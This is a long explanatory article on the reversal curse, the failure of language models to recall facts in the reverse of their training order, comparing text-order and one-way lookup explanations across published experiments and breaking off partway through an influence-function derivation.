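# The reversal curse in language models: training-text order and one-way fact lookup as explanations

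## What is the reversal curse, and what are the two explanations?

The reversal curse is the failure of language models to recall a fact in the opposite order to the one in which their training text stated it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. When they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, who the actor Tom Cruise's mother was, it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it did not name Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Yet a model like GPT-4 can easily answer the second question if the prompt first states that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

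The Cruise example is not ideal. Outsiders don't know what text OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so they can't show that it contained this fact in only one order. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals, which would reduce its accuracy more on questions about a celebrity's mother than on questions about the celebrity. Cruise's mother also goes by more than one name. In an online discussion of the paper, Berglund and colleagues conceded that they should have highlighted a different case. Their main evidence comes from training models on facts about invented people, which lets them control the order.

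### The definition

Researchers usually write the learned fact as "A is B". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, call A the source and B the target, and keep these labels fixed whichever one a later question mentions. In "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the source is Tom Cruise and the target is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A forward query gives the source and asks for the target ("Who is Tom Cruise's mother?"), and a reverse query does the opposite ("Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"). A model shows the reversal curse if, after training on a fact in the forward direction only, it can answer the forward query but not the reverse one. Reversal accuracy is the share of reverse queries about such facts that the model answers correctly.

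Berglund and colleagues also give a stricter definition in terms of probability. Let n be the name that goes with a description d, and let m be another name picked at random. After training on "n is d", a model shows the curse if P(n | d), the probability it assigns to n when the prompt contains d, is no higher than P(m | d). A model that answers wrongly but still gives n a slightly higher probability than m does not meet this definition.

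In "A is B", "is" is shorthand for a relation between A and B. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) write the fact as A R B, where R is the relation, and the reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The inverse of "has as mother" is "has as child". Swapping the names of Tom Cruise and his mother but keeping "has as mother" would make him the mother. Some true sentences have no valid reverse. A white horse is a horse, for example, but a horse need not be white. A model that does not reverse such sentences is behaving correctly, so a fair test has to use relations whose inverse follows.

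### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model in the technical sense, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive language model generates text from left to right: it picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Its probability for a whole text is therefore a product of next-token predictions:

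p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. At each token of the training text, the training procedure computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that makes the actual next token more probable, and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. A token that the model has to predict during training is a prediction target. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and experimenters use it to give a model new facts.

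When a model trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has to predict every token, including "Cruise", from the tokens to its left. The mother's name comes after "Cruise", so the model can't use it to predict "Cruise". The sentence therefore trains the model to produce Pfeiffer's name from Cruise's, but not the reverse.

After training, the fact is in the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. A fact can also be in context, meaning in the prompt. The reversal curse concerns only facts in weights. If the prompt contains "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" followed by a question about who Pfeiffer's son is, the model can copy the name from the earlier sentence.

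Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer. The attention layer carries information forward along the text by using the vectors at the current and earlier positions, while the MLP layer processes each position on its own (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Each layer adds its output to the existing vector. After the last block, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

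### The text-order explanation

One explanation is the order in which facts appear in the training text. People write a great deal about Tom Cruise, and some of it mentions his mother. Far fewer texts begin with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and go on to her son, and Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is why models are worse at naming her son than his mother. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, extend this explanation to facts in general. A very common fact is likely to appear in both orders somewhere on the internet. But word and fact frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few items get most of the mentions and the rest get very few. Many facts occur only once, and therefore in only one order. A famous name does not help much if the other half of the fact is obscure, as with the parents of celebrities.

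The weak version of the text-order explanation is that models, as companies now train them, can answer in the order or orders that their training text uses for a given fact. The strong version adds that the imbalance between orders in the text is the whole cause. On this view, nothing about the network prevents reversal. The model has been trained on too few facts in both orders to learn the rule, and a corpus that stated most facts both ways would teach it to reverse the rest.

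There is a reasonable argument that a model should generalize from one order to the other. People vary the order in which they say things, so a corpus that contains "n is d" is more likely to contain "d is n" than the same sentence with a mismatched name. A model that had learned this regularity would, on learning a fact in one order, also raise the probability of the other order. Berglund and colleagues call this meta-learning, since the model would be learning from the whole corpus how to learn from each sentence. Golovneva and colleagues do not commit to the strong version, and also count left-to-right training as a possible contributor.

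### The one-way lookup explanation

The other explanation is about how the network stores facts. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, put it forward in a Twitter thread in September 2023. To finish the sentence about Cruise's mother, a model has to recognise "Tom Cruise" in its input and connect it to the output "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Nanda compares this connection to an entry in a lookup table that runs from A to B. The reverse query requires the model to recognise "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and produce "Tom Cruise". Because different parameters handle recognising a name and producing it, training on the forward sentence does not train the parameters that the reverse query needs. *DiffER* (2026) puts the same idea more briefly, describing MLP layers as memories in which a key retrieves a value but not the other way round.

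According to the weak version, the network stores "A gives B" and "B gives A" as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues contrast this with a single representation of the fact, with no direction, that could be retrieved from either name. One commenter in the discussion with Berglund and colleagues compared these to two ways of designing a database. The database can store a family's address once and have each member's record point to it, or it can copy the address into every record. If the address is copied, changing one copy doesn't change the others.

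The strong version holds that only training the model to produce A from B can create the second entry. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that earlier work on remedies commonly makes a similar assumption, that reliable reverse answers require training on the reverse direction, and they set out to refute it. Nanda's thread is closer to the strong version, and Nanda wrote that no fix came to mind.

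### Where the two need each other

In their weak versions, the text-order and lookup explanations depend on each other. One-sided text would do no harm to a system that stored facts symmetrically. A traditional knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and the relations between them, can return either end of a link regardless of which was entered first. The text-order explanation therefore holds only if a language model does not convert one order into the other by itself, and separate entries for the two directions would explain why it doesn't. But separate entries would cause no visible trouble if the training text stated every fact in both orders, because ordinary training would fill in both, so the lookup explanation also requires lopsided text. The curse may have gone unnoticed for so long because the facts people ask about most are the most likely to appear in both orders.

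The strong versions of the two explanations cannot both be true. If a better-balanced corpus would teach a model to reverse facts it was trained on in only one order, then the model doesn't need direct training on the reverse order to learn it. The model might still store the two directions separately, since it could learn to store both whenever it is trained on one.

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary left-to-right models because the order of the text and the direction of prediction change together. Such a model can be trained to produce A from B only where B comes before A in the text.

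### Fixes that would tell them apart

The most direct remedy, used by Golovneva and colleagues, is to train on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, keeping names in their normal word order. A sentence about Cruise's birth that starts with "Cruise" and ends with his mother's name becomes one that starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise". Both explanations predict that this will work, because the reversed text puts the target before the source and the model has to predict Cruise from a context containing Pfeiffer. In the online discussion of the original paper, one commenter said that such a fix would sidestep the interesting problem, which was that learning one order does not carry over to the other.

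More informative experiments change one of the two factors and hold the other fixed. Experimenters can train a model on many facts in both orders but include the test facts only in the forward order. They can also keep the text the same and change what the model has to predict. In masked training, the model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones, so hiding the source, A, in "A is B" makes it predict A from B. A useful control hides other tokens but never the source. Ma and colleagues propose adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is related to whom.

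The strong versions make these predictions about reversal accuracy:

| Change to training | Strong text-order version | Strong lookup version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed copies of the test facts | Success | Success |
| More paraphrases of the test facts, all in forward order | Failure | Failure |
| Other facts in both orders, test facts forward only | Success | Failure |
| Text order unchanged, source hidden and predicted from target | Failure | Success |
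| Text order unchanged, other tokens hidden but never the source | Failure | Failure |
| Identity sentences added, test facts forward only | Failure | Failure |

The third and fourth rows distinguish between the two explanations. The fifth is a control for the possibility that any success in the fourth comes from some general benefit of hiding tokens. Success in the last row would be hard to reconcile with the strong version of either explanation, though the weak claim that the two directions have separate entries could still be true.

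The fourth row is less clear-cut than it looks. Experimenters can leave the order unchanged for networks that read text on both sides of a gap. A left-to-right model cannot use the text after a gap, so Coda-Forno and colleagues, following earlier work, place a copy of the sentence with the source blanked out before the complete sentence. Each sentence keeps its order, but the target now comes before the source in the sequence as a whole, and a defender of the text-order explanation could point to that. Jeon and colleagues raise a difficulty for the lookup explanation. Filling the gap in "___ is B" trains the network to recover A from a B to its right, whereas the reverse query puts B on the left. The lookup explanation predicts success only if the network can use the same entry in both positions.

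Other remedies change how the model answers without changing its weights. A user can ask the model to list celebrities with their mothers and then find Mary Lee Pfeiffer in the list. Each line of the list is a forward lookup, and reversing the right line is easy once it is in the prompt, so both explanations allow this to work. Such remedies also bear on a separate question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examines whether, for facts in general, a model that fails to answer lacks the fact or has it but cannot recall it. If the reverse entry is blank, there is nothing to recall. But picking Tom Cruise from a list of possible sons does not show that the entry exists, because the model may only be looking up the mother of each name on the list.

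## How complete is the failure?

The first controlled tests found an almost total failure. In Experiment 1 of *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on one-sentence facts about fictitious people, such as Daphne Barrington, a film director. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, so the models could not have learned these facts in pretraining.

The dataset had three subsets of 30 facts each. The name-first subset gave the name before the description, and the description-first subset did the opposite. The both-orders subset gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers wrote 30 wordings of each fact for each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 documents. They tested the models with questions and sentence openings that were not in the training text, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

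The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 50.0% on name-first facts and 96.7% on description-first facts when the query followed the trained order. On reverse queries, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. Exact matching is a harder test for descriptions than for names, which partly explains the 50.0% but not the 0.0%, since reverse queries about name-first facts ask for a name.

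In Experiment 3 the same researchers replaced descriptions with instructions. They trained Meta's Llama-1 models on 1,100 question-answer pairs. One version of the training text put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the text also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 pairs, which appeared only as instructions. Models scored above 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few correct answers in the answer-first case to chance, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions and a model can sometimes be right by repeating an answer it learned for a similar question.

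### The likelihood test

Accuracy counts only the answer a model gives. If training had raised the probability of the correct name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would have learned something about the reverse direction but would still score zero. Berglund and colleagues therefore also measured probabilities. For each name-first fact, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability of the correct name. They compared this with the figure for an incorrect name picked at random from the fine-tuning data.

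The comparison between the correct name and a random name covered three training runs at each of four model sizes, 12 runs in all. The difference was not statistically significant in any run, whether tested on the averages or on the whole distributions. The correct name's average log-probability was typically around −10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. In 11 of the 12 runs, it was slightly lower than the random name's.

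This is stronger evidence than a list of wrong answers, because it could have revealed a link too weak to change the answer. But each test used only 30 facts, so it can't rule out a very small gain. The choice of comparison names may also matter. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrity dataset and compared the probabilities of four candidate names. The model scored near zero, although guessing would give 25%. It always gave higher probability to names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. If some of the random names in the original test came from the description-first or both-orders subsets, the same bias could have raised their probability and hidden a small gain for the correct name.

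### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues tried to make the failure go away. None of their changes produced reversal:

| Change | What they tried | Result on reverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | GPT-3 with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters | Correct name no more probable than a random one |
| Training settings | 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size for the smallest GPT-3, 12 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 | Accuracy near 0% |
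| Paraphrases | 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order | Accuracy near 0% |
| More data | 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 wordings of each | 0.0% in one run of the smallest GPT-3 |
| Prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors instead of the model's weights | One fact in 30 wordings, with ten runs on Llama-1 | Matching description no more helpful than a mismatched one |
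| Other facts in both orders | 30 such facts in Experiment 1, and 1,000 pairs in Experiment 3 | Near 0%, and below 7% |

Most of these failures fit both the text-order and lookup explanations, because the changes leave the test facts in their original order and never make the model predict the source from the target. The last row is more informative, because the strong version of the text-order explanation predicts success if there are enough such facts.

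Thirty facts may be too few to teach a general rule, but later experiments used far more. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on 20,000 invented facts and the reverses of 19,800 of them. Its accuracy on the 200 missing reverses was close to zero. The model could recall facts in the trained order and could reverse a fact given in its prompt. These seem to be the two abilities the task needs, but the model did not combine them.

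Other researchers got the same result with different models. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, and found reversal accuracy near 0% after ordinary next-token training. In one of their datasets, 40% of the training sentences also appeared in reverse. In *RECALL* (2025), a model trained on examples of a relation and its inverse still scored 0 on the reverses left out of training.

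Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also got 0.0% from standard transformers, whatever their depth, when each invented entity had a two-token name. But when they gave each entity a single learned vector instead of a name, the same kind of transformer could reverse facts it had trained on in only one order. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

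These experiments count heavily against the strong text-order version, at least for models that read ordinary names. Wang and Sun's exception is hard to reconcile with the strong lookup version, because their model never trained on the reverses it was tested on. But giving each entity a single symbol is not enough by itself, since the entities in *Latent learning* and *RECALL* were also single tokens and those models failed. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best result reached during training, which may explain some of the difference.

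### Facts in the prompt

The clearest exception is when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three worked examples, then a statement in one order, and asked for it in the other. Every model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset into Gemini's prompt. Accuracy on the reverse queries was close to the maximum, compared with near zero after fine-tuning on the same documents. The model can therefore reverse these facts, but lacks a way to do so when it has to recall them from its weights.

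Models can also have trouble reversing a fact that appears in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, Gemini's accuracy fell significantly. Small models can fail even with ordinary names and a single sentence of context. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) gave models prompts such as "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is" and compared the probabilities of the two names. Small models built like GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, assigned a higher probability to "John" after training on up to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text. So did GPT-2 itself, which had trained on far more text. Mistral 7B, a larger model, assigned a higher probability to "Michael", the correct answer.

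Borazjanizadeh and McClelland suggest the small models take a shortcut and copy the name that stood in a similar position in the previous sentence. This may also explain why the smallest GPT-3 did so well in the earlier test. In that test, the statement to be reversed contained one name and one description, so a model asked for a name could copy the only name in the statement. The father-son prompt has two names, so the model has to work out which one fits.

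More training can remove this weakness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the smallest version of GPT-2 on similar prompts about family relations and friendships. The model correctly completed 6% of the prompts about inverse relations ("father" and "son") and 8% of those about symmetric ones ("friend"). The researchers then continued its training on synthetic text that stated such relations in both directions. Accuracy stayed below 40% with 30,000 training samples but reached about 99% with 50,000. The people in the test prompts did not appear in the training text, so what the model learned also worked for new names.

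A model can thus lack the skill of reversing a fact in the prompt and later acquire it. The reversal curse proper remains in models that have this skill, such as Gemini and the transformer in *Latent learning*.

### Where the failure is only partial

Models do better on reversed questions when the test lists the answer as an option. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct was trained on some facts stated with the name first. It answered 94.8% of open questions about them correctly in the trained order and 3.3% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions about the same facts, it picked the correct name for a description 65.7% of the time. It may have done this by recalling the description for each listed name, which follows the trained order, rather than by true reversal. For facts stated with the description first, its multiple-choice accuracy was close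 to random guessing in both directions, even though it answered 95.8% of open questions correctly in the trained order.

Related knowledge can also help. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues built a dataset about categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words so that pretraining could not supply the answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemini chose the correct reversal more often than chance. The researchers suggest that other facts in the dataset hinted at the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely without any reversal. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues removed most of these hints and accuracy on such questions fell, which supports this explanation. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the original version of the dataset with Gemma-3 4B but required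 the model to produce the answer itself, and accuracy was again near zero.

Zhu and colleagues report a milder failure in models that they trained from scratch. When the text stated only that A is the father of B, accuracy on "Who is the father of B?" peaked at around 50%. Their documents were paragraphs of several sentences in shuffled order. If another sentence in the paragraph mentioned B before A, the model would have been trained to some extent to predict A from B.

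In the same study, under good training conditions, models scored above 95% on "Who is the son of A?", although the training text never stated the answer in those words. This question changes the relation from "father" to "son" but keeps A before B. The gap between forward and reverse queries was much the same for symmetric relations such as friendship, where the relation word doesn't change with direction. These results indicate that the models had learned what the relation words mean and that the order of the names was the obstacle.

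### Limits of the evidence

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is difficult to prove, since some untried setting might produce reversal. They used fine-tuning because pretraining a model would have cost too much, and their training documents were single invented sentences. Real articles often state a fact in both orders within a few lines and surround it with related information, and both could help a model answer reverse queries. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents, which avoided the artificial text, but they could not control GPT-4's training data.

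The failure also occurs in models trained from scratch, so it is not limited to fine-tuning. But the text used in those experiments is even more artificial, consisting largely of arbitrary tokens or sentences filled in from templates. The replications also used fairly modest models, the newest being Gemma-3 4B. None of these studies fine-tuned one of the leading models of 2026 on one-directional facts.

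## Does the order of facts in training text predict which direction a model can answer?

If the text-order explanation is right, a model should answer well when a question follows the order in which its training text states a fact, and badly when the question reverses that order. Researchers have tested this by asking about real celebrities, using models whose training text is secret, and by training models from scratch on text the researchers wrote. Both sets of results fit the prediction, but only the experiments with models trained from scratch can rule out other causes.

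### Celebrities and their parents

In Experiment 2 of *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. The researchers then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs (a chart in the paper shows 28%). The test was lenient because a parent may have several children. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted it as a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once.

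GPT-4's 79% accuracy from child to parent covers all the parents the researchers asked about, while its 33% accuracy from parent to child covers only pairs in which it had already named the parent. On those pairs, its accuracy from child to parent is 100% by construction. The selection also leaves out any fact that GPT-4 could recall only from parent to child, so it exaggerates the gap.

As with the Cruise example, it is hard to attribute the gap to word order because the training text is unknown and the models may have refused to answer. To check whether refusals explained the gap, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which are not trained in how to respond to users. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. But the wording of the prompt may matter. The researchers instructed models to answer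 "I don't know" when unsure, and they note that small changes to the prompt could raise accuracy.

Fame is harder to rule out because it and word order go together in this experiment. "Tom Cruise" is common in training text and nearly always means the same man, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is rare and may be the name of several people. A question that starts from the parent gives the model a weaker cue, so it could be harder to answer even if the training text used both orders equally often.

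### Counts from open training text

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count what is in it. These counts support one part of the text-order explanation, the long-tail argument that many facts are mentioned too rarely to appear in both orders.

He, He and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly training text mentions different entities in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*. They searched Dolma, an open 11-terabyte training corpus, for the names of entities in Wikidata5M, a large database of facts. About two-thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. Models also recall rare facts less reliably. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability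 that the model recalls it correctly. That correlation does not measure whether recall differs by direction.

He and colleagues did test direction, using OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developer, Ai2, also publishes Dolma. They chose relations that hold both ways, such as marriage, and asked about each pair in both orders: "Is X married to Y?" and "Is Y married to X?" The table shows the share of marriages that the 32-billion-parameter model recognised. It covers pairs in which one spouse had more than 100,000 mentions and the database lists the more famous spouse first.

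| Mentions of the less famous spouse | More famous name first | Less famous name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both spouses had more than 100,000 mentions, the order of the names made no significant difference. He et al. conjecture that training text tends to put the famous name before the obscure one because famous entities are more often the subject of a sentence, and subjects usually come first.

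The data can't confirm this, because they include how often each name appeared but not which came first when both appeared together. The gap could come from fame alone. The task also differs from a reverse query, because the question contains both names and the model only has to say yes. The comparison uses true statements, so a model that is more likely to say yes when a question opens with a famous name would produce the same pattern.

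Counting the documents that mention both names doesn't solve the problem. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports such counts for the training text of OLMo 3, a later model in the series. Let c(s) be the number of documents that mention the subject, c(o) the number that mention the object, and c(s,o) the number that mention both. The share of the subject's documents that also mention the object is P(o | s) = c(s,o)/c(s), and the share in the other direction is P(s | o) = c(s,o)/c(o). These look like measures of direction, but dividing one by the other gives

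P(o | s) / P(s | o) = c(o) / c(s)

The number of shared documents cancels out, leaving only how common each name is relative to the other. Researchers have to record which name comes first to learn anything about word order.

*Black Big Boxes* (2024) used an open corpus to count how often pairs of adjectives appear in each order, and compared the counts with language models' preferences. The relative frequency of the two orders was the best predictor of adjective order, with an accuracy of 86.8%. The order of names in a fact is harder to count, because the two names may be many words apart and a text that contains both may not state the fact.

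No published study appears to have counted how often each order of a fact occurs in an open corpus and compared the counts with reversal accuracy. As a first step, Berglund and colleagues proposed in 2023 looking for facts that training text states in only one direction. This could be done with existing data from other researchers, who had found mentions of entities in the training text of two open models using entity linking, which works out who or what each name refers to. To separate the effect of order from that of fame, a study would also have to compare facts whose entities are mentioned about equally often.

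### Texts with a known order

We know the order of some training texts even when the rest of the corpus is secret. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave GPT-4 sentences from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after. GPT-4 gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The novel's fame can't explain this gap, because the test used the same 2,873 pairs of neighbouring sentences in both directions. But the test is not quite like recalling a fact, because the forward task only requires the model to continue a text it has memorised, which is what it was built to do.

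The Bible is an exception. GPT-4 could often find the verse before a given one by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the new number. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that verse numbers appear both before and after verses in online text. The model could therefore recall the number from the verse and the verse from the number, each in an order found in its training text.

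Other researchers have taken the order of facts from Wikipedia. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) used passages in which one entity appears before another and asked questions in both directions. Mistral 7B, a left-to-right model, did far worse when the answer was the entity that appeared first, getting only about 5% of those questions right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and also found that they had more trouble in this direction.

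The newer models in that study do far better than the near-zero scores in fine-tuning experiments would suggest. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro recalled roughly two-thirds of the facts. This is consistent with the text-order explanation, because a fact on a Wikipedia page may also appear on other pages that state it the other way round. But it means that the order in a single source is a weak guide to what a leading model can answer.

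### Synthetic biographies

In their main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li knew what the training text contained because they generated biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained models on them from scratch. Each biography had six sentences, one each for the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The name always came before these facts. One biography began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and the later sentences referred to her as "she".

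The researchers then tested the model on what they call inverse search, which means naming a person from some of the facts about them. In the hardest of the ten versions, the model had to give a full name from a birth date alone, which often didn't identify a single person because there were fewer possible birth dates than people. In the easiest, the model was given all six facts and had to provide only the first name.

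The researchers trained the models for inverse search on reverse questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the other 50,000, whose biographies were in the training text but whose reverse questions were not. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added these questions after pretraining, and in another they mixed them with the biographies from the start.

Inverse search accuracy on the test people was near zero on all ten tasks, including the easiest, even though the models had learned the biographies. When each person had five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences, models fine-tuned on forward questions answered them with an average accuracy above 96.6%, compared with 9.7% when each person had a single biography. Rewording and shuffling greatly improved forward recall but made no difference to inverse search. Inverse search also failed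 in models about 5.5 times larger that trained on biographies of up to five million people, and in three different transformer designs.

In four further datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to the second sentence, the third or the end, so that some or all of the facts came before it. Accuracy on inverse search improved only in these datasets. They note that the task is then no longer a reversal, because the text already gives the facts before the name.

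This is good evidence for the weak version of the text-order explanation, because the researchers controlled all the text, the people were equally obscure, and moving the name changed the result. But the same evidence counts against the strong version, since the models had 50,000 people to learn from and still could not name the others.

Whether a model can recall a name from a fact seems to depend on whether the fact comes before the *first* mention of the name in the training text. In some datasets, every sentence began with the person's full name, so the birth date in one sentence came before the name in the next. Inverse search still failed, likely because the name was already in the text and the model could copy it instead of recalling it from the birth date. If so, an article that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space and later says "the first woman in space, Tereshkova"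 may do little to teach a model to recall her name from that description. A study that counted orders in a real corpus should then look at first mentions.

Order also affected forward questions. In the biographies, the city where a person worked depended entirely on their employer. When the employer always came before the city in the training text, models could give the employer and then the city, but did much worse when they had to give the city first. They had apparently learned to get the city from the employer and not directly from the person. Models trained on shuffled sentences did well in either order.

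### Word order or the meaning of relations

A model could also fail a reversed question because it doesn't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu and colleagues designed their study to separate this possibility from the effect of word order.

For one set of invented people, the training text gave relations in both directions, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so the models could learn how the words relate. For 500 test groups of three people, it gave only one direction. Four kinds of question about a test fact then vary the relation word and the order separately:

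| Relation word | Gives A, asks for B | Gives B, asks for A |
|---|---|---|
| "Father", as in the text | "A is the father of who?" | "Who is the father of B?" |
| "Son", the inverse | "Who is the son of A?" | "B is the son of who?" |

Accuracy was much lower in the right-hand column, whichever word the question used. An earlier study, *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024), found the same thing with four training formats and eight questions about parents and children. Models did well when the question kept the order of names from training, and the relation word made almost no difference.

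The right-hand column was above zero, however, perhaps because the shuffled sentences sometimes put B before A. Of the five sentences in each test paragraph, one said that A was B's father, one linked B to a third person, and the others gave the three people's jobs. Four of the sentences mentioned A or B, and two of those mentioned only B, so B appeared before A in about half of the paragraphs. The match with the peak accuracy of around 50% is probably a coincidence. But Allen-Zhu and Li's original biographies never put a fact before the first mention of the name, and their models scored near zero.

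Zhu and colleagues also report that training on both orders largely removes the gap, but the experiment behind this claim doesn't test reversal. The training text stated people's jobs both ways ("chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef"), and accuracy was almost identical on two question formats, "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?" Both formats give the person and ask for the job, so the models never had to name who works as a chef. The result shows that rewording a question does little harm. The text also included the test people's own jobs in both orders, so the models did not have to generalize from other people's facts.

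### Why one order does not teach the other

Text order predicts which questions a left-to-right model can answer, but this leaves open why learning "A is B" doesn't also teach the model to get from B to A. Suppose a system stored one number for each pair, p(a,b), for how likely a and b are to go together, and worked out both directions from it:

p(b | a) = p(a,b) / p(a)  and  p(a | b) = p(a,b) / p(b)

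A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and "a then b" is a different sequence from "b then a". It has no built-in joint probability p(a,b) shared by both orders. If it did, raising p(a,b) while leaving p(a) and p(b) unchanged would raise both p(b | a) and p(a | b). *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) therefore attributes the curse to next-token prediction, which doesn't guarantee anything about p(a | b) when a always comes before b.

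Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that the training method matters as well as the text. They trained a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, on the same kind of facts, stated only with A before B. The gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared, and reverse accuracy was about 4% higher on average. They rearranged the paragraphs for this model and treat the result as qualitative, so the comparison isn't exact.

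Training on one sentence often changes a model's answers to questions it never trained on, so reversal is possible even though nothing guarantees it. Berglund and colleagues briefly sketch why training on "A is B" doesn't teach the model the reverse. The training may change the network's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. Changing the representation of B to contain information about A would also make sense, but the gradient is "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicts B from A now, not on whether it will later have to predict A from B.

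## What do influence functions show about word order?

Berglund and colleagues called the gradient "myopic", a claim about how a single training sentence changes a model's weights. Counting how often a corpus states facts in each order can't test this claim, because the counts don't measure how the model responds to the text. Influence functions come closer to testing it, by estimating how much the probability of a given output would change if one more example were added to the training data. Shortly before Berglund's team published, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They found that a sentence has far less influence on an answer when it states the fact in the opposite order to the question.

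### The question and the formula

The direct way to measure the effect of an example is to retrain the model with that example added. This would take a full training run for every example, which is impractical for a large model. Influence functions instead use calculus to estimate how the weights would shift if the example counted very slightly more, then extrapolate to the effect of adding it.

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, which is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to z. Training looks for the θ that minimises J(θ), the average loss over all examples. Now add z with a small weight ε. At the new minimum, the total gradient is zero:

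∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the direction in which the best parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

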